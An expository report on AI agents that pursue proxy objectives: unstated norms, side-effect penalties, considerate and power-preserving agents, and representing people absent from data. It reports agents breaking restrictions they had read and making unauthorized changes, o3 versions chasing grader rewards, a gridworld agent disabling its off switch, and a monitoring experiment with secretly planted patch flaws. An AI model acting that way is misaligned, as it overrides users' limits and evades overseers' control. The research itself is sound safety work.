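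In 26 of the tasks, the limit was an unwritten social norm. GPT-6 Astra was consistently safe on 22 of those, so it could infer most of these norms from general knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't consistently safe on any. Li and colleagues had chosen tasks that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed, so all these agents would probably do better on ordinary office work. The norms were also those of reviewers who mostly worked in the United States.

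An agent can discover some unstated needs only by looking for them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, describe a user who wants to share a colleague's earbuds, one each, to hear a podcast. The agent has to notice that the phone is set to stereo with the balance far to one side. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 such scenarios, though it met an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each. Models often failed because they acted without first checking the calendar, the device or the user's settings. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the scenarios for difficulty, keeping only those that at least one leading model failed and another passed.

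Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how much agents depend on being told. They ran the same 48 tasks with the restrictions stated, stated vaguely or left out:

| Restrictions | Agents finished the task | Agents obeyed the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Vague | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Left out | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The last row shows that a user who checks only whether the work is finished would see no difference. We can't conclude from it that agents lack common sense, because some of the missing rules may have been impossible to guess.

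An agent that can't guess a rule could still ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimated how agents would have done if someone had answered all their questions. When the goal was missing, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the restrictions were missing, obedience would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because agents rarely asked. A missing goal stops the work, but an agent can finish without noticing that a restriction is missing. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, these agents often didn't know what they were uncertain about.

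Agents don't always ask for clarification, even when a request is obviously ambiguous. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which a user wants to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but two emails fit that description. The agents had been told to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on such tasks. They also made unauthorized changes in 8.4% of runs on tasks with other kinds of trap.

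Agents also don't become much more careful when mistakes would be more serious. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents vague requests to maintain software systems, such as deleting "the old one" when several things fitted that description. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent. They were barely less willing to act when there were signs that the action would affect a shared, live system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious planner, by contrast, would be more likely to choose another route if the worst case were worse.

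### Finding a rule and breaking it

An agent can also know about a limit and cross it anyway. Li and colleagues examined one unsafe attempt for each task that an agent failed, and recorded what went wrong:

| What went wrong | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a restriction in the records and broke it | 15 | 28 |
| Stretched an approval to cover something else | 6 | 10 |
| Never found the decisive record | 1 | 2 |
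| Failed to infer an unstated limit | 8 | 29 |
| Total | 30 | 69 |

Half of GPT-6 Astra's failures involved a restriction it had already read. It was consistently safe on 85% of the tasks that depended on social norms, but on only 66% of the tasks where the company's records stated the limit. So telling the agent more about what people wanted would not have prevented most of its failures.

An agent can read a restriction without realizing that it applies to the request, which may explain some of the 15 failures. Li and colleagues found no case in which an agent worked out a limit by combining several records and then ignored it. The agents in *AM-Bench* almost always obeyed restrictions stated clearly in their task materials. This suggests that where a rule appears matters, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

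Sometimes an agent breaks an unstated rule in order to satisfy a stated one. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a script to add one file's contents to another, without duplicating them if it runs again. The agent's script avoided duplicates by emptying the first file after copying it, though the user had never asked it to change that file. Four leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the particular harm that the researchers were looking for. Chen and colleagues had searched for tasks that led weaker agents to cause harm, so the figures show that stronger agents still make many of the same mistakes, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

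Training could widen the gap between what a model knows and what it does. A language model could probably explain why a diabetic patient benefits from seeing the same doctor, but the clinic's score doesn't reward it for acting on that knowledge. A model that gets better at inferring unstated wishes may also get better at inferring what its grader rewards, and later training versions of o3 were increasingly inclined to do what their graders rewarded.

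## Can an agent be made to leave alone what it cannot measure?

Another approach is to limit how much an agent changes its environment, so that it does less damage even if nobody has taught it what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in the ideal case where the agent keeps every feature the proxy omits exactly at its starting value. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, an agent that starts at (3, 3) and has to leave beauty alone ends with a true utility of 6.58, compared with 4.25 for an unrestricted optimizer.

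An agent can't deliberately hold a feature constant if it doesn't know the feature exists. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of change that don't need a list of valuable things.

### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

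total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is the state against which the current one is compared, and β sets the size of the penalty for deviating from it. An agent crossing a room will walk around a vase, because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the few seconds saved. An agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, since the reward is larger than the penalty.

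*Relative reachability* measures deviation by what the agent can no longer get to. R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is already in state y, shrinks with the number of steps from x to y, and is 0 if the agent can't get there. If s is the current state and b the baseline:

deviation = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

In one of their gridworlds, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. It can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Suppose the two paths take 5 and 7 moves, and the room has 100 possible states. Pushing the box into the corner puts 80 of them permanently out of reach, while pushing it right does so for only 10. If we count only whether a state can be reached, not how many steps it takes, the deviations are 0.8 and 0.1. If the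 penalty is β times the deviation, with β set to 10, and is applied once, the short path earns 50 − 5 − 8 = 37 points and the long one earns 50 − 7 − 1 = 42, so the agent takes the long path.

A cruder penalty depends only on whether the agent can restore the baseline exactly. It can't after either push, because moving the box back would leave the agent on the wrong side of it. Both paths receive the full 10-point penalty, so the agent pushes the box into the corner, which scores 35 points instead of 33.

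### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the customer eats it, the agent can't return to the starting state and is penalized, so it takes the sushi off the belt first. A booking agent with this baseline might similarly try to stop a patient from changing doctors.

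The agent could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent doesn't interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to undo the deviation, which researchers call *offsetting*.

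The *stepwise inaction* baseline removes both incentives by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed damage, such as from placing a vase on a moving belt, it also has to predict what would happen later if it acted and if it did nothing. But doing nothing isn't always a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

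### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Checking every pair of states is impractical outside small gridworlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which tracks the agent's ability to pursue a few extra goals:

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward for action a in state s. Qᵢ is the best score the agent could still expect on extra goal i after an action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the agent could score 10, 6 and 4 on three extra goals if it did nothing. Pushing the box into the corner changes these scores to 4, 6 and 2, a total change of 8 out of 20, so the penalty is 0.4λ. Pushing the box right changes them only to 9, 6 and 4, so the penalty is 0.05λ.

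The extra goals can be random because an agent that wedges a box into a corner or breaks expensive equipment becomes worse at many goals at once, probably including the one its designers intended. If the agent avoids such damage, the designers can still correct its objective later. In the gridworlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The version of AUP that planned ahead passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, while an ordinary agent trapped a crate, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch.

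AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses to discourage agents from disabling their off switches. An agent about to be shut down could achieve more by disabling the switch, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. However, penalizing gains also discourages improvements.

### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the SafeLife benchmark, a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die according to simple rules. An agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones, but none for preserving the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how far those green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

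Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents with a single extra goal, which software generated from random exploration. They compared these agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
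| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The penalty may have raised rewards by steering the agents toward useful behaviour while they were still learning. It would make the task harder for an agent that already played perfectly. In separate runs on the first task, AUP earned 98% of the ordinary reward with just over half of the side effects. On the third task it was much slower, averaging about 780 steps per game compared with 472.

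A simpler penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changed unless the agent acted. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty, and when new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually scored nothing. AUP also fails if its penalty is too large, because the agent stops moving.

SafeLife tests only the case where the agent can observe what the reward omits. The green cells were missing from the reward, but the agent could see them on the grid. But the clinic's booking log doesn't record the warehouse worker's lost pay. A booking agent's description of the world would be the same with or without the loss, so no penalty computed from that description could reflect the loss.

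### Whether other people can still reach their goals

AUP and relative reachability protect the agent's own options. Patients can lose something that makes no difference to what a booking agent could do next, such as an interpreter on the phone line. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward an agent partly for how well others will be able to do after it has finished. Leaving out a discount for delay, the agent receives this on its last step:

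final reward = α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × ΣP(V) × V(final state)

Each V describes how good a state would be for someone who might use the place next, and P(V) is its probability. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to other people's prospects. In their gridworld, agents share the only key to a factory. Suppose the agent loses 3 points by putting the key back, and the next user can expect 10 points with the key in place and 2 without it. If α₁ is 1, the agent returns the key whenever α₂ × 8 is greater than 3, which means α₂ must be above 0.375.

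Designers can replace the sum with other rules, and their choice can change what the agent does. Suppose the clinic's agent could drop its interpreters and use the money for faster appointments. Service would improve from 8 to 10 for the four in five patients who speak English well and fall from 6 to 2 for the rest. The average would rise from 7.6 to 8.4, so an agent that maximizes the average would make the change. If the rule gave no credit for making anyone better off than they started, the average would fall to 6.8 and the agent would keep the interpreters. It would also keep them if it considered only whoever is worst off. None of these rules would protect the patients who need interpreters if the designers had given their interests a probability of zero.

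Alamdari and colleagues tested their agents in gridworlds and assumed that other people's behaviour was fixed. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) keeps that assumption in its example of a robot chef that must leave a shared kitchen usable for the students who cook there next.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and make people's power the whole objective. They define power as the ability to attain many possible goals. With one common setting for each of two parameters, their formulas are:

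one person's power = log₂ ΣC(g)²

combined power = −log₂ Σ2^(−each person's power)

C(g) is the chance that the person attains goal g, reduced if attaining it takes a long time. Someone who could certainly attain any one of eight goals has 3 units of power. Two such people have a combined power of 2. If one of them had 5 units and the other 1, their combined power would be only about 0.9, even though their individual units would still add up to 6. The agent therefore has a strong reason to help the weaker person.

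Heitzig and Potham argue that an agent with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They reason from simple imagined situations. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), concludes only that such objectives might be safer than maximizing utility directly.

The objective counts how many goals people can attain, not which ones. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a similar problem with an older measure called empowerment, which could stay the same if an agent replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase. The objective could count a patient as more powerful if she lost her doctor of nine years but gained access to two new ones.

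These approaches need different knowledge about the people affected:

| Approach | What the agent needs to know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability and AUP | Nothing about anyone's goals, but its description of the world must include whatever it might damage | Losses that don't appear in that description |
| Considerate agents | How good each outcome might be for others, and how likely each possibility is | Interests that the designers left off the list |
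| Preserving human power | Who is affected, which goals people might have and how they would pursue them, but not what anyone actually wants | People missing from the model |

Leaving someone out of the last approach even improves the score. In the unequal example, a designer who forgot the person with 1 unit of power would calculate a combined power of 5 instead of 0.9.

### Restraining language-model agents

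AUP needs estimates of how well an agent could pursue its extra goals, which are hard to get for a language model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces these estimates with scores from weaker models that review each proposed action. The system takes the agent's own score for an action and subtracts λ times the total difference between the reviewers' scores for that action and their scores for a safe default. It then adjusts λ according to whether the action was a violation. If the target is one violation in twenty actions, and λ adjusts at the speed used in the paper's coding experiment, λ rises by 0.285 after a violation and falls by 0.015 after each clean action, so nineteen clean actions cancel one violation.

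In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. They never told it to do this in the quickest patch, which served as the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch.

| How the system chose patches | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
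|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% flawed | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% flawed | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at the stricter target it lost most of the benefit of thorough work. The trade-off was milder in a text adventure game with labelled ethical violations, where a 15% target cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the average reward. A 5% target cut the rate to 6.2%, but the reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 that an agent earned by always choosing the safest action.

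Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires a safe default and feedback on whether each action caused a violation. The method can therefore restrain an agent whose main objective omits something, as long as somebody measures the harm afterwards. It controls the average rate of violations, which Overman and Bayati say makes it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

### Optimizing less

Designers can also limit how hard an agent optimizes. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, a design by Jessica Taylor that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose an agent has a million possible plans, and a disastrous plan has the highest score by mistake. A maximizer chooses that plan every time, while a quantilizer that draws from the top 1%, or 10,000 plans, chooses it once in 10,000 decisions on average. Over 10,000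 such decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is still about 63%.

Quantilizers work best against rare errors like this one, and help less when the options that score high also tend to neglect what isn't measured. In Neth's world, every state with at least 4 units of happiness has at most 2 of beauty, so a random choice among the happiest states would still sacrifice much of the beauty.

Another way to limit optimization is to stop early. Neth proposes that designers let a system pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. Karwowski and colleagues suggested a similar rule for reinforcement learning in 2024. Designers need to know whether true utility is rising or falling for this, but they don't have to measure it.

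Neth acknowledges that this can be hard to tell. The damage may be delayed, as it was in the Prussian forests. Things may also get worse for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, and the designers would have to work out the cause. The rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, since a proxy can do harm from the start. The rule also fails if the system resists being switched off.

### Changing the proxy as the world changes

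Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can do much better if they know which features are the most and least sensitive, meaning those where a small increase in resources adds the most and the least true utility. In each round, the designers give the agent a proxy containing only those features, and the agent holds everything else constant. If they keep updating the proxy in this way, the world approaches the best possible state.

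Suppose people value happiness (x), beauty (y) and friendship (z) equally, so true utility is x + y + z. The three features use 2ˣ, 2ʸ and 2ᶻ units of resources, and 28 units are available. The world starts at (4, 2, 3), where the features use 16, 4 and 8 units. A small increase in beauty takes the fewest resources and a small increase in happiness takes the most, so the first proxy covers those two. The agent shifts resources from happiness to beauty until each uses 10 units, which raises true utility from 9 to 9.64. Friendship, at 8 units, now takes the fewest resources to increase, so the next proxy pairs it with happiness. Balancing those two raises true utility to 9.66, and further rounds approach the maximum of 9.67.

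The proof requires the compactness condition from the paper's main theorem, along with smooth utility and cost functions whose shape ensures that any local optimum is also a global one. It also requires the other features to stay constant. If the agent can change them and may waste resources, the only choice that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. If it doesn't waste resources, updating the proxy can still help, provided the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

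Neth replies that this solution assumes away the original problem. Any feature might become the most or least sensitive, so designers have to be able to measure all of them and how much each contributes to true utility. The agent also has to hold constant features that it may not be able to measure. If designers could do all that, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy.

His objection is decisive for features that nobody can measure, but weaker for those that are just expensive to measure. A clinic can't phone every patient after every booking, but it could phone a sample twice a year and change the agent's score if continuity of care had suffered. Neth accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure. He also notes that developers can track several proxies at once, though all of them may omit the same thing.

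### When the present is the problem

Limiting change makes the most sense if the present is already fairly good. Suppose Neth's world starts at (3, 0), with no beauty. An agent that leaves beauty alone will raise happiness until it reaches (4.25, 0), where an unrestricted optimizer would also finish. This doesn't harm beauty, but it uses up the resources that could have restored some.

Similarly, a penalty based on inaction doesn't discourage the agent from leaving the clinic's phone menu in English only, because the menu would stay that way if the agent did nothing. AUP could even penalize the agent for adding a second language, if doing so let it pursue more of its extra goals. The same problem affects repairs. With a stepwise baseline, an agent that mistakenly disconnects the phone line is penalized for doing so, but its later actions are compared with leaving the line disconnected. Reconnecting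 the line doesn't cancel the first penalty and may incur another.

Penalizing only losses would let the agent make improvements without penalty, but it would bring back the incentive to disable an off switch. A small λ leaves the agent freer both to help and to do damage. Designers could exempt particular changes, such as adding languages, but they would have to know which changes people need.

Considerate agents that maximize average welfare, and agents that maximize human power, do have a reason to help people who are badly served now. But the agent's model has to include those people, and the callers who gave up on the clinic's menu left no record that could be used to model them.

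## Can absent people be represented by weighting, sampling or simulation?

To learn about the callers who gave up on its English-only menu, the clinic could send staff and interpreters to a random sample of local households to ask who had tried to see a doctor. This requires very few assumptions about the missing people, because they answer for themselves. Cheaper methods, such as working from records the clinic already has, require more assumptions.

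### Deciding against the estimate

A lender can't use a survey to learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, since the applicants may not know either. To find out, it has to make some of those loans. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) recommends leaving part of each decision to chance, so that no kind of applicant is certain to be rejected. Deciding against the current estimate to test it is called *exploration*.

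Take the lender that earns $100 on a repaid loan, loses $900 on a default, and wrongly predicts that 85% of group B would repay. If the prediction were right, each loan to group B would lose $50 on average, so approving 20 of the group's 200 applicants at random would lose about $1,000 on average. Since 95% would repay, the 20 loans would actually earn about $1,000 on average. But 20 loans wouldn't be enough to show which rate is right, because even at an 85% rate, 19 or more would be repaid about 18% of the time. After 200 loans, the two rates would be easy to tell apart.

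Borrowers who default also bear some of the cost. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* tries to learn more from each loan by combining repayment records with predicted outcomes for rejected applicants, then correcting for bias in the predictions. In tests on partly synthetic data, its algorithm did about as well as one given every outcome.

Exploration can also burden one group more than another. Suppose a new drug cures 50% of patients, while the best existing treatments cure 60% of group A and 80% of group B. Doctors don't yet know that the new drug is worse, and they need to try it on 100 patients to find out. This would mean 10 fewer cures if the patients came from group A, compared with 30 fewer if they came from group B. The plan that loses the fewest cures therefore uses only group A, which already has the less effective treatment, and group B benefits from the knowledge without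 taking part.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, prove that policies that minimize the total loss from exploration put it on disadvantaged groups in this way when they can. They propose a rule from bargaining theory that measures how much less each group loses than it would by exploring alone, and maximizes the product of these reductions. If either group would need 100 patients on its own, the rule takes 50 from each. Group A then loses 5 cures instead of the 10 it would lose alone, and group B loses 15 instead of 30. The total loss is 20 cures, twice the smallest possible total. In a case study with real data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the fairer division raised the total loss only slightly.

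### Making a few answers count for many

If some members of a group do respond, an analyst can make each of them count for more. *Inverse probability weighting* divides each answer by the chance of observing it:

estimated average = (1/N) × sum of (answer ÷ chance of observing that person)

Suppose the clinic asks its 1,000 patients whether they got the care they needed:

| | Patients | Got the care they needed | Reply rate | Replies | Weight of each reply |
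|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 800 | 90% | 50% | 400 | 2 |
| Patients who need interpreters | 200 | 40% | 10% | 20 | 10 |

Of the 420 people who reply, 368 (88%) got the care they needed. With the weights, the 360 English speakers among them count as 720 and the 8 patients who need interpreters count as 80. The estimate becomes 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, which is correct. But the 20 respondents who need interpreters now represent 200 patients. If one of them had answered differently, the estimate would change by 1 percentage point, compared with 0.2 points for an English speaker.

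Weighting works best after deliberate exploration, because the chance of including each person is then known. If a lender approves one in ten applicants at random, each approved applicant represents ten. A clinic that weights patients' replies has to estimate its reply rates.

Weighting fails for people who had no chance of replying. Suppose another 100 people hung up at the phone menu and never became patients or got care. The true figure for all 1,100 people is 73%, but the weighted estimate is still 80%. The clinic can't give the missing callers a larger weight because it has no answers from them.

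Weighting also fails when data are missing not at random. Suppose the 20 replies from patients who need interpreters come from 16 of the 80 who got care and only 4 of the 120 who didn't. The weighted estimate is then 88%, hardly better than the unweighted 90%.

### Guarding against the worst case

To calculate these weights, the clinic has to know which patients need interpreters. Developers of a speech recognizer often don't know who its users are. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a training method for such cases. They start from a model of how badly served users disappear:

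next round's users = current users × share who stay + new arrivals

Suppose 1,000 people from each group join every round, and the share of a group's users who leave each round equals the system's error rate for that group. A group with a 10% error rate levels off at 10,000 users, and one with a 50% error rate levels off at 2,000.

Ordinary training speeds up these departures, even when nothing rewards the system for driving people away, because it minimizes the average error. Suppose 501 users want the answer −1, 499 want +1, and each user's error is the distance from the answer they want. Answering 0 gives everyone an error of 1. Answering −1 lowers the average to 0.998, so training favors that answer, although it doubles the error for 499 people. More of them then leave, and the errors of those who remain count for even less in the average used to train the next model.

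Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimize the highest average error that any sufficiently large group could have. In practice, their method ignores errors below a threshold, squares the amount by which the others exceed it, and averages the results. Suppose one model gives nine users an error of 1 and the tenth an error of 5, while another gives everyone an error of 2. The first has the lower average error, 1.4, but with a threshold of 1 it scores 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 and the second scores 1, so the method selects the second. Designers have to decide how small a group to protect, but they don't need to know who belongs to it.

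The researchers tested this with autocomplete systems built from tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Crowdworkers retyped tweets and rated the systems, and the researchers used the ratings to simulate how the user base would change. For the African-American English tweets, which were the minority, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

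Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended the method to people who change their behaviour in response to a model. They proved that repeated worst-case training converges under conditions similar to those for ordinary retraining. In one test with artificial data, the method raised accuracy for a 20% minority from 54% to 66%, but lowered the majority's from 90% to 74% and overall accuracy from 84% to 73%. They had built the data so that their simple model couldn't fit both groups well.

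The majority can lose much less when one answer can satisfy both groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-case idea to human feedback. A single reward model did poorly for small groups. It predicted 70% of the second group's choices when two groups of annotators were equally large, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when that group made up one in eleven annotators.

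MaxMin-RLHF sorts annotators into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. At every step, it trains the language model to satisfy whichever group is currently worst off. In one comparison, the data had ten majority annotators for each minority one. After ordinary training, the model's answers beat the original model's 56% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 58% and 56%. In an earlier test with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text, so a short positive review could satisfy both. The majority lost about a point at most across all the comparisons, though each comparison used only 50 prompts.

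Worst-case training can't distinguish a neglected minority from an attacker who feeds the system strange data, since both produce large errors. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for decisions such as loans, where the group it protects may not be one that has suffered discrimination. They add that no algorithm can control the error for a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the data.

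### Asking a language model instead

GPT-4 simulated all the annotators in the main MaxMin-RLHF experiments. Using a language model in place of survey respondents is called *silicon sampling*, a term Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys, including their race, age and party, and had it predict their votes. Its predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, an election held after its training data ended in 2019.

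The descriptions included party loyalty, which makes most American votes easy to guess. For people with no leaning toward either party, the correlation in 2020 was 0.02. These independents also tend to know least about politics and are least likely to vote, so the method failed for the people who already have the least influence.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) suggest in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that such failures arise partly because text rarely states who wrote it, and when it mentions a group, the writer is often an outsider. They compared four models with 3,200 people, some describing their own group and some imitating another. When asked to speak as a person with impaired vision or a non-binary person, the models often sounded more like the imitators. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration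 as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group. Making GPT-4's output more random turned the text into nonsense before it fixed this. These models date from 2023, but newer ones have related problems. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) points out that a simulation can get the total for every question right even if none of its simulated people resemble real ones. Suppose half the population answers yes to two questions and half answers no to both. If half the simulated people say yes only to the first question and the other half say yes only to the second, the total would still be 50% yes on each.

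Kumagae and Kaneko measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated person. They took the distance within which 95% of real people had a match, then divided it by the same figure for matches between real people. A score of 1 means the simulation represents people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse. On a survey of values, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer separately from the human totals, which ignores how a person's opinions are connected, scored 1.16. Stronger models sometimes did better than that, but none matched a simple statistical method that models how pairs of answers go together. Both statistical methods had the advantage of using data from the people they were trying to match.

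Simulation errors are uneven elsewhere too. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research from Singapore in which simulation worked best for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents and much less well for Malays aged 35 to 44. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) covers 30 European countries and reports that averaging the opinions of neighbouring countries estimated a country's opinions better than the language models did.

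### Twins of real people

A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular person, based on what that person has said. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the participant and the twin new questions. Across 164 outcomes, the twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. But the full set of answers helped the model rank people, raising the correlation between simulated and real answers from 0.15 to 0.20. Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

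Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got better results. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to questions from a long-running social survey:

| What the prediction used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
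| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Accuracy also varied less with education and income when the model had the interview and survey answers. But these answers didn't improve its predictions of what people would do in games played for money. Peng and colleagues asked about a wider range of new situations, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. In the Netherlands, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that people's survey histories made simulated totals more realistic but were of limited help in predicting individuals.

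So the best simulations are of people who have already said a lot about themselves. These simulations could still be useful, because one interview can help answer many later questions, and Park and colleagues lost only 2.3 points of accuracy when they discarded 80% of the transcript. A clinic that reached some of its missing callers once wouldn't have to interview them again before every change. For callers the clinic has never reached, the model would have to rely on general knowledge of people like them, and the clinic would have no answers to check the simulation against.

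### People and animals who can never answer

Nobody can survey animals or people who haven't been born, so some governments appoint advocates for them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't overrule them. The Swiss canton of Zurich had a lawyer who represented animals in cruelty cases from 1992 to 2010.

An advocate can respond to a problem that nobody foresaw, but the people or animals represented can't correct or dismiss an advocate who gets their interests wrong. The advocate may also depend on the institution they criticize. A fixed rule is harder to ignore and requires less guesswork about what anyone wants. For example, to limit how far a city may draw down its groundwater, we need to assume only that future residents will need water. But a rule covers only the harms people thought of when they wrote it,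 and it can't adjust if a new benefit would outweigh the harm it forbids.

A language model asked to speak for a hen faces an extreme version of the problem Wang and colleagues describe, since outsiders wrote all of its training text about hens. Hens can provide some evidence themselves. Researchers have measured how hard hens will push against a weighted door to reach a nest, which is closer to sampling than to simulation. Future people can't provide even that kind of evidence, and present choices will affect what they come to want.

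### Being predicted and having a say

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates adults with different skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Even if such a simulation predicted people's views perfectly, it wouldn't give them a say. A model might have predicted how many Detroit residents opposed facial recognition, but that wouldn't have let them put a different question on the council's agenda or vote a councilmember out. Wang and colleagues point to a history of others speaking for disabled people. For example, relatives and carers of autistic people have sometimes pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wishes for accommodation and less stigma went unheard.

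The objection is strongest where people have a right to decide. It matters less if the clinic wants to know which of ten reminder messages might confuse patients, since it can't ask everyone about every draft. It could have a model look for problems, then show the best drafts to real patients. A simulated complaint is a good reason to check with people, but simulated approval is much weaker evidence because models tend to leave out the unusual people who are most likely to object. If simulation is cheap, the clinic could also come to see consulting real patients as a waste of money.

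### Reasons to stay unmeasured

Some people are missing from data because they don't want to be recorded. A patient without legal residence may try to stay out of a clinic's records for fear that the clinic will share them, much as Tuscans avoided a census they knew was for taxes and conscription. Collecting more data about such patients could make their lives worse, even if it made the clinic's estimates more accurate.

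Simulation is a particular threat to people who withhold answers because it can supply those answers anyway. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained direct answers to only about one survey question in ten, but gave the model a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. For example, it could infer that a full-time student probably had no boss at work. A digital twin is also a poor guide to whether the real person would agree to such inferences, since the twins in Peng and colleagues' study rated online targeting as less intrusive than the real people did.

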